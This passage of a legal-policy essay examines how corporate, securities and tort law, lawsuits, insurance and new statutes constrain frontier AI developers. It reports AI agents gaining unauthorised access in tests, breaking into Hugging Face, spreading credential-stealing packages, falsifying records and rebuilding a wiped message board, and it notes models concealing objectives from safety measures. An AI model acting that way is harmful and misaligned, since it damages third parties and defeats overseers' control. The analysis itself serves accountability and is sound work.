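Texas went further that year. Its Senate Bill 29 wrote the business judgment rule into statute and let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3%, to bring a derivative suit. In the first major test, a shareholder with 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares accused its directors of breaching their duties after the airline stopped letting passengers check bags for free. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* explains that the court dismissed his case in March 2026 because he needed about 15 million shares to sue.

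The Texas Lawbook reports that the Southwest shareholder sent his complaint to the board in April 2025. The new law took effect on 14 May, the board adopted the 3% rule two days later, and he sued in July. The court applied the rule even though he had complained to the board before it was adopted. A Texas board that receives a shareholder's letter objecting to a training run could therefore adopt the same rule before the shareholder has time to sue.

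SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Law Overhaul*. If it applies the full 3% threshold, shareholders need $30 billion of stock to bring a derivative suit for every $1 trillion the company is worth. That is 15,000 times the $2 million that lets Anthropic's shareholders sue over the balancing duty. Shareholders can combine their holdings, as Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* notes. But if Musk owns about 42% of the company, as reports before the listing indicated, objectors would need about one in nineteen of the remaining shares. The big index-fund managers often hold enough stock to reach 3% alone, but they rarely bring such suits.

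The threshold also weakens the rule against knowing lawbreaking. Texas, like Nevada, keeps that exception, so SpaceX's directors could still be personally liable for approving an illegal training run. But there may be no shareholder who both wants to sue and owns enough stock to do so. A legislature that wanted a safety law to bind SpaceX would need to have a public official enforce it.

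## What disclosure and fraud rules can do

The SEC already enforces securities law. It can investigate and sue a listed company without owning any shares, so Texas's 3% rule does not block it. Investors who bought or sold shares can sue too. But these suits mostly concern what a company told investors, so their value for safety depends on how much of the danger a developer has to disclose.

### What a listed company has to publish

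A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, who controls it and the main risks of owning the shares. SEC staff review drafts and ask for changes, and the company cannot sell the shares until the statement takes effect.

SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed enough, not whether its plans are wise. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. If a developer truthfully disclosed that its next model would probably cause a disaster, the SEC could not stop the share sale on that ground. Some US states used to judge offerings on their merits, and in 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial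 public offering because officials thought them too risky. Such reviews protected buyers but not bystanders, and Congress ended them in 1996 for shares on the major exchanges.

After listing, the company files an annual report, the 10-K, with audited accounts and a section on risk factors. It files shorter reports during the year and must announce certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive, within four business days. The list of these events has no item specifically for a dangerous result in a safety test. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) notes that false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC action, private lawsuits or criminal charges. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

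Outside these required reports, a company can often stay silent. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence, only over omissions that make the company's own statements misleading. A developer that never describes its safety tests is therefore at less risk of being sued than one that does.

### Which facts are material

Most of these duties cover only material facts. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its size.

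Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion knows of a 2% chance that one of its models will cause an accident that halves the company's value. The expected loss to shareholders is $10 billion, and an investor would probably want to know about it. Now suppose the accident would kill a thousand people in a country whose courts could not reach the company, and would cost shareholders almost nothing. The risk to life could be just as large as in the first case, but it might not be material.

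Human extinction is an odd case under this test because it would make shares in Anthropic and shares in a brewery equally worthless. An estimate of its probability therefore wouldn't help an investor choose between the two. The chance of a smaller disaster, a public backlash or strict new laws affects Anthropic more than the brewery. This may be part of why developers describe catastrophic risk to investors mainly as a risk to the business.

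Courts treat vague praise as immaterial, on the theory that no sensible investor relies on it. A company is therefore hard to sue for calling itself "deeply committed to safety." If it claims that an outside laboratory tested every model, someone can check that, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague statements.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's October registration statement contains an unusually long list of warnings. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk factors at 69,800 words, against 15,600 when Meta went public. Length is weak evidence of candour, because warnings also protect the company. An investor who loses money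 on a risk the prospectus clearly described will find it hard to claim deception.

Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The sentence, reproduced in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), doesn't estimate how likely this is.

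The warnings about misaligned models, which behave in ways their developer did not intend, are more specific. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Claude models do a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of their successors. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic adds that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

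According to Mills, Anthropic also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

A company has a good legal reason to report incidents like these. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data. Alphabet kept quiet and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue, because warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

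Anthropic tells investors that it has lobbied for rules that could slow its own growth and will probably continue to do so. It wants industry-wide standards governing how AI is used to speed up AI development, so that capabilities do not advance faster than safety work. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will not otherwise slow down unless its rivals do too. On his reading, its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails. These statements are consistent, but they mean that investors have invested in a plan that the company is asking governments to restrain.

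### What its staff said in September

Seven weeks before the filing, several Anthropic employees discussed the same risks in much plainer language. In his resignation posts, Jacob Coxon accused the company of being "locked in a race to get there first" (Beatrice Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

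Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that he warned in his September essay that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He also acknowledged that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, a remark Olson (2026) discusses in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. That same week, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had printed a spoof prospectus that included the risk factor "We do not know how our products work."

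The condition attached to the warning matters more than the missing percentage, which is the obvious difference between the two accounts. In its prospectus, Anthropic makes catastrophe conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards. Hubinger and Marks said that nobody yet knows how to build adequate ones, and Marks said current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, and he seems right about this.

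That doesn't make the registration statement fraudulent. Anthropic also warns that its models may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures, and a careful reader could infer much the same thing from that. Courts consider all the information available to investors, which by October included Coxon's posts, with 169 million views by paddo's count. An estimate of the chance of extinction is also an opinion, and opinions are hard to prove false. The law gives a developer good reasons to report a break-in accurately, but much weaker reasons to tell investors how likely its leaders think extinction is.

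### A developer that overstates its testing

Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $50 each. It states in its prospectus that an independent laboratory tests every model before release to see whether it could help with biological weapons, but the company skipped the test for its last two models. A year later a newspaper reveals this, and the shares fall from $60 to $42 in a day. A slump in technology shares accounts for $3 of the fall.

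People who bought in the offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. Their starting damages are the price they paid minus what the shares are worth when they sue, which is $8 a share. If the company proves that the slump caused $3 of that loss, buyers recover $5 a share, or $500 million if all of them still hold their shares. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, so buyers don't need to prove that anyone lied. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

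Someone who bought later on the stock exchange, at $60, would normally rely on Rule 10b-5, the antifraud rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. This buyer has to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The recoverable loss is the part of the price fall that the revelation caused, or $15 a share. The buyer need not have read the prospectus, because courts presume that the price of a heavily traded share reflects the company's public statements.

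If one of the untested models helped someone make a pathogen and 2,000 people fell ill, their injuries would not affect either calculation. The Supreme Court decided in 1975 that only people who bought or sold shares can sue for damages under the antifraud rule, so even a shareholder who held the same shares throughout cannot sue under it. The people who fell ill would have to bring a personal injury claim instead.

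Private suits would punish the developer less if its investors cared little about safety. If they thought skipping the tests was a sensible way to save three months, the share price might not fall at all, and no investor would have a loss to recover. The SEC could still fine the company, since it does not need to prove that anyone lost money.

When Boeing settled the SEC's charge that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX, the SEC set up a fund for investors who had lost money, not for the families of crash victims. After the first crash, Boeing had publicly called the plane as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found that MCAS posed a safety issue. The company paid $200 million in the 2022 settlement, and its former chief executive paid $1 million.

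When a company pays for deceiving investors, its current shareholders and insurers bear most of the cost, and some of those shareholders are the investors it deceived. Officers have more to fear from the SEC and prosecutors, who can fine them personally, bar them from running listed companies or, for a wilful lie, seek a prison sentence.

### What companies report about AI

What Anthropic publishes is not typical of most companies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a program to search more than 30,000 annual reports for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 110,000 matches. Over 7,000 US companies had filed the reports for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. The researchers count all 43% as calling AI a material risk, because the law reserves that section for the most significant risks. But a company would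 have been counted for a single sentence about a competitor's use of AI.

They then read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as new regulation, and about losing to competitors. The technology firms tended to attribute social harms to other people's misuse of AI, and rarely to their own systems. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, although Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were in the sample.

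A later study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), looked beyond the United States and beyond annual reports. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers used a language model to find passages in 539 public documents that acknowledged any of 24 specific AI risks, and people checked every classification. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The study estimates that the figure for the top 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus eight percentage points.

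The two results are compatible because the first study counted any mention of AI among a company's risks, whereas the second required a company to recognise a particular risk. Both studies also found the same omissions. Saeri and colleagues compared the documents with the judgements of 272 experts and found almost no mention of several risks the experts considered most severe, including dangerous capabilities and racing at the expense of safety. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

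The sample left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not listed at the time. Disclosure is also an imperfect sign of what companies do, since a company can manage a risk without publishing anything, or publish a warning and do nothing. Even so, listed developers have disclosed little about the most serious risks under general disclosure law.

More specific rules might do better. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after a British rule required them to report those emissions. This is the best evidence here that disclosure rules can change what companies do. But emissions are measured in a common unit, which lets outsiders compare them across companies and years. Nobody has an equivalent unit for misalignment, and a rule that only asked developers to discuss it would probably produce more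 boilerplate.

### SpaceX's ban on class actions

Private suits deter fraud only if investors can afford to bring them. In the example, someone who bought 100 shares at $60 lost $1,500, far less than the cost of the lawyers and economists needed to prove the case. A class action solves this by letting one investor sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

For decades, the SEC's staff discouraged companies from going public with rules that forced shareholders to resolve disputes in private arbitration instead of court. In September 2025, the SEC announced that such a rule would no longer delay a listing. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, explains that the Supreme Court has read the Federal Arbitration Act as generally requiring courts to enforce arbitration agreements, so the SEC decided to focus on whether companies disclose these rules and let courts decide whether the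 rules are valid.

SpaceX used the new policy in June. The law professor Mohsen Manesh describes its bylaws in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). They first send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court. That court can hear claims about the prospectus under the 1933 act, but not fraud claims under the 1934 act, which Congress reserved for federal courts. The bylaws send those fraud claims to arbitration. Shareholders may not sue as a class in court or in arbitration, or join a class action against the banks that sold the shares.

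In most other respects, the arbitration works like a court. For example, the arbitrators must give reasons, and a judge can review their legal errors. Manesh thinks SpaceX set out to remove only the class action.

A pension fund that bought 5 million shares in the example would have lost $75 million and could still afford to sue alone. The ban would mostly eliminate claims by small investors. If they suffered half of the losses, the amount the company could expect to pay for a false statement would fall by about half, and so would the deterrent effect of private suits. The SEC could still bring cases, but it has limited staff and its priorities change with each administration.

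The scheme may not survive. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said that shareholders would certainly challenge it, and that it could leave SpaceX facing an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Courts have not settled whether buying a share counts as agreeing to arbitrate, or whether a company can ban class actions in court as well as in arbitration. Delaware prohibits companies incorporated there from forcing internal disputes into arbitration, though federal law might override the ban. For now, where a developer incorporates affects how much it risks by misleading investors about safety.

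### Developers that stay private

Private developers have to disclose less than listed ones. The antifraud rule applies when they sell shares, but they don't have to file public annual reports unless they meet a size test in section 12(g) of the 1934 act. Since 2012 that test has generally required more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders on the company's books or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. The shareholder count largely excludes employees who received shares as pay. A company with 200 institutional shareholders can therefore remain exempt even if it is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

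Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, proposes additional triggers for reporting, such as valuation or revenue, so that the largest private developers would file the same reports as listed ones without having to sell shares to the public. Moini argues that these companies have become infrastructure, citing a roughly 12-hour OpenAI outage in June 2025 that disabled other businesses' customer service tools. The proposal matters most for OpenAI, which is still private and may not list until next year, and for newer laboratories.

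One objection is that large private companies such as Cargill and Mars normally publish little, and that forcing companies to open their books merely because they had grown would set a bad precedent. Moini accepts this for almost every industry but thinks businesses are coming to depend on frontier AI too quickly and deeply to treat it the same way. Private investors can also demand information by contract, although that doesn't help the public. Moini's claim that the change needs no new statute is doubtful because Congress wrote the existing thresholds into the act.

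The proposal would do little about a malicious owner, who might escape a revenue trigger like the one in California's act and would have no reason to report honestly anyway. Moini does not present it as a safety measure and considers securities law the wrong way to regulate safety. But the proposal would make a private developer's finances, major contracts and governance public, and officials would need much of that information to enforce any other law.

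### Using the warnings as evidence

On the scale of four degrees, securities law requires developers to provide information. It makes them pay if what they publish is false or misleading, but not if it is true and alarming. It comes closest to imposing a condition by requiring a company to disclose enough before it sells shares. It does not limit the training or release of a model.

A company's disclosures can still matter under other laws. Someone injured by a misaligned model could cite Anthropic's prospectus to show that the company foresaw that kind of harm. A shareholder who accused the directors of ignoring warnings could point out that they had signed a document describing those risks at length. Insurers and legislators can also use Anthropic's admission that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

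Disclosure can also protect a cautious company. Anthropic has warned investors that the rules it supports could delay its models and slow its growth, so a buyer of its shares who later complained about such a delay would have a weak case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily, so investors would struggle to claim that its chief executive hid his intentions.

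The same uses give companies a reason to disclose less. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage firms from admitting the limits of their systems, much as it discouraged DuPont from studying its chemical. Anthropic complains in its registration statement, quoted by Lansing, that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it than of "less transparent competitors". A law requiring every developer to disclose the same facts would remove that disadvantage, but it would have to cover danger to the public directly, whether or not investors considered it important.

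## Making developers pay for harm

People injured by a model have no claim under securities law, but they may have one under tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongly harms them, even without a contract. Tort law already exists and applies to private developers as well as listed ones, so it is the best place to look for the prices in premise 3. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that he expects tort law to be the main law governing physical danger from frontier models as long as advance regulation stays weak.

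### Carelessness, defects and dangerous activities

Most tort claims are for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, so a developer may already have to pay if it carelessly builds, stores or releases a model that injures people or damages property. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If a $2 million monitoring system would have removed a 5% chance of a $100 million loss, it would have prevented an expected loss of $5 million, so a developer that left it out was probably careless. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales when someone else's payment system goes down.

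Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct, which is why Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers it one of the most promising approaches to AI. To show that a design is defective, a claimant in most US states must point to a safer, reasonable alternative. Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as one, letting a mother pursue a claim over her son's suicide. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a European directive will make such claims easier from December. The directive expressly covers software and lets a court presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it may not be a product, since nobody has sold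 it.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that they should add advanced AI. Courts consider, among other things, whether a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. As evidence of such a risk, claimants could quote developers' own staff, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who has said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Courts also consider how useful the activity is. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

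The choice between negligence and strict liability matters for frontier development because negligence law mostly affects how carefully a company does something, and has much less effect on how much it does. A developer that takes proper care owes nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has no financial reason to train fewer or smaller models, whereas strict liability would give it one. *We should push for no-fault liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that under a fault standard, a developer that investigates its models' dangers may be collecting evidence against itself, and DuPont's executives reasoned in much the same way.

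### What a claimant has to prove

Axios reported that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If that person sued, the defendant might be the man, the company that built the agent, the cloud provider or the developer of the underlying model, and each could blame the others.

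The claimant does not always have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, compares this to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event alone. That inference works when everyone knows how a careful driver behaves, but there is no similar agreement about how to test a frontier model. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have struggled for decades to define reasonable care even for ordinary software.

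Causation could be harder to prove than fault. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen. The victims would have to show that he would probably have failed without the model, while the developer would argue that he could have gotten the same advice from a library or a rival's chatbot. The developer would also argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause. That second argument is weakest when the developer's own AI agents do the damage without a human attacker.

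### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July, hired outside investigators and told law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own. About 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 joined the attack, according to LawAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

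OpenAI also told the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It is unclear whether any law required a report in either case.

American officials began by asking for information. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened its own investigation in September. That month, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping it gave no assurance that people could keep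 control of more capable systems.

Hugging Face would probably have a reasonable negligence claim, because OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May. The federal computer crime statute looks less useful because it requires intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* observes that no person at OpenAI intended the break-in. The LessWrong post would meet the requirement by treating the agents' intent as the company's. Even a successful negligence claim would mostly recover the cost of investigating and rebuilding some servers, which is trivial for OpenAI and has little to do with what made the incident alarming.

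### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment and lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew to be dangerous.

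Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public with promises of strict controls and constant monitoring. By his account, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. He also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. A nuisance claim suits this kind of danger because a court can order a defendant to remove a hazard before it hurts anyone.

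Xinhua reports that California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

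The request for court orders matters more. A judge could forbid OpenAI to test certain models until it had secure facilities and human monitoring, and could hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. Such an order would be a condition on the scale of four degrees, and it would apply to work inside the company, which consumer law seldom covers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. The problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic has disclosed similar break-ins by its own models, but courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932,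 a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs did at the time.

Four advocacy groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, have gone further and sued five developers. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction from a California court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting resources to fight the practice it objects to, so the groups may meet this requirement. It will be much harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry on the basis of its own warnings.

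### The suits over ChatGPT

Other states have used consumer protection law against OpenAI's finished product. Florida sued in June 2026, accusing the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida seeks damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. It also named Altman as a defendant, so he could have to pay personally.

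Eight more states followed in October. According to Boone, they allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

If these states win, OpenAI may have to check users' ages or change how ChatGPT responds to someone in distress. It could do both without training a smaller model or delaying the next one. The lawsuits still raise the cost of releasing a model carelessly, and they protect people whom ChatGPT may be harming now.

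No court appears to have ordered a frontier developer, on safety grounds, to change how it trains or tests its models, and the California suits are too recent for a decision. There are precedents for intervening in development on other grounds. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to a court order to destroy algorithms it had built with illegally collected children's data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement required it to destroy pirated copies of books, though not the models. Nuisance cases can be very slow. California counties and cities began suing paint manufacturers over lead in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks, but only if the state presents strong evidence that it is likely to win.

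### When the harm exceeds the company

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and its shareholders could lose no more than that, however much harm its models caused. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, Anthropic's whole value corresponds to about 135,000 deaths, and any deaths beyond that number would not add to the financial deterrent.

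Shareholders can therefore still gain from a risk that is bad for society. If delaying a model would cost $30 billion and remove a 1% chance of a $7 trillion disaster, the delay would prevent $70 billion of expected harm but save shareholders only $17.5 billion of expected losses.

Victims would collect much less than $1.75 trillion, because most of that value is profit investors expect in future, which a disaster might eliminate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion before the listing, which added roughly $105 billion. The total would cover about 3% of the damage in the example, and suppliers would also claim a share of that cash.

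### Compulsory insurance

One proposal would require developers to insure against harm they might cause, as drivers must. Insurance guarantees some money for victims, and insurers can reward careful developers with lower premiums.

US nuclear law shows how this might work when one insurer can't carry the risk. Each nuclear plant must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, and a similar scheme could give AI developers the same incentive. But the law also caps what operators owe, which weakens the deterrent against the worst accidents.

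AI insurance is hard to buy even for ordinary lawsuits, let alone for the kind of catastrophe Anthropic has warned investors about. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI could not get as much cover as its lawsuits might require, according to a 2025 report cited by Econofact. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers lack reliable data on how often AI causes large losses.

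Semafor is fairly hopeful, because insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks in the 2010s and adapted by raising premiums and narrowing their cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is less hopeful. It says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security, so they learned to price bad security but did little to improve it. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's, to give insurers better data.

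Compulsory insurance would deter the largest developers less than its supporters might hope. The broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. Anthropic's shareholders already have more than twice that to lose. A $50 billion policy would help victims get paid, but it wouldn't increase the shareholders' possible loss. The same policy would change much more at a start-up worth $5 billion. If a law required $500 billion of cover and nobody would sell it, the rule would amount to a ban. Legislators who want a ban should probably enact one openly instead of leaving it to insurers.

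### Charging for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested another remedy in 2024. If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts could make a developer pay some of the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that show it was risking one.

Suppose a developer's work carries a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion more than the company could pay. The expected harm that a court could not collect is then $10 billion a year. If near misses happen in one year out of ten, a court would have to charge $100 billion for each one to cover that. A company as large as Anthropic could pay that much. But a jury would have to estimate the annual chance of disaster, and experts' estimates of such risks differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

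The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula in 2023 that doesn't require an estimate of this kind:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the developer must pay and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum that keeps the payment substantial even when the harm was small only by luck. F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of aggravating conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Legislators would choose M and F in advance. Hanson would make the liability strict, so claimants wouldn't have to prove carelessness to recover damages, although careless monitoring would increase the amount owed.

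If H is $100 million, M is $10 million, F is 2 and three conditions apply, the developer owes $110 million × 8, or $880 million. Here is how the eight conditions might apply to the July incident.

| Hanson's condition | Did it contribute in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| The AI was improving itself | No sign of it |
| It acted as an agent | Yes |
| It could do a wide range of tasks | Yes |
| It deliberately deceived people | Yes, some agents falsified their records |
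| Its owner monitored it negligently | California alleges so |
| Its values had changed greatly | No sign of it |
| It fought its owner for control of itself | Arguable, since agents rebuilt a message board that OpenAI had wiped |
| It stole other people's property | Probably, if taking data counts |

If Hugging Face lost $5 million and five conditions applied, with M and F as before, OpenAI would owe $480 million. It would owe $240 million if four conditions applied and $960 million if six did. Lawyers would therefore fight over every condition, and some of the conditions are vague. Still, a court could more easily decide whether an agent deceived its owner than whether the chance of extinction was 0.1% or 1%.

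US constitutional law is a serious obstacle to both proposals. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual harm will rarely be acceptable. In the $880 million example, the extra payment is 7.8 times the harm, so a court might allow it. For the July incident, it would be 95 times. The court has allowed higher ratios when serious misconduct happened to cause little loss, and a formula in a statute would at least give developers fair notice. A company also can't pay more than its assets, whatever the formula requires. With five conditions, a harm of about $55 billion would produce a bill above Anthropic's market value, so the multiplier is useful mainly for accidents well below that size.

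Another objection is that heavy liability would suppress useful work. *How Should AI Liability Work?* warns that such liability could bring the software industry's growth to a "dramatic halt". The objection has some force, because a developer that pays for all the harm its models do but receives only part of the benefit may withhold models that would do more good than harm. It has less force against penalties for deception or unauthorised break-ins, because software can be useful without either.

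Large penalties for near misses would also give developers more reason to hide them. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself, but outsiders may never detect an agent that escapes from a test and does no obvious damage. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI had kept about two-thirds of its known losses of control from the public even without such a penalty. Penalties for near misses would therefore work only if developers had to report them and faced a real chance of being caught if they didn't.

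## What the frontier AI statutes now in force require

Premise 4 is that statutes can add limits that existing law lacks. For example, a statute can require a developer to report a near miss, which liability law doesn't do. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted a law that covers frontier models, but only California's and the EU's apply today. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

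The last column of the table grades each kind of provision by the four degrees of constraint.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million of revenue | As California | As California | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | |
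| Must publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | As California, in more detail | As California, plus audit results | Summary of training data | Inform |
| Must report incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Inform |
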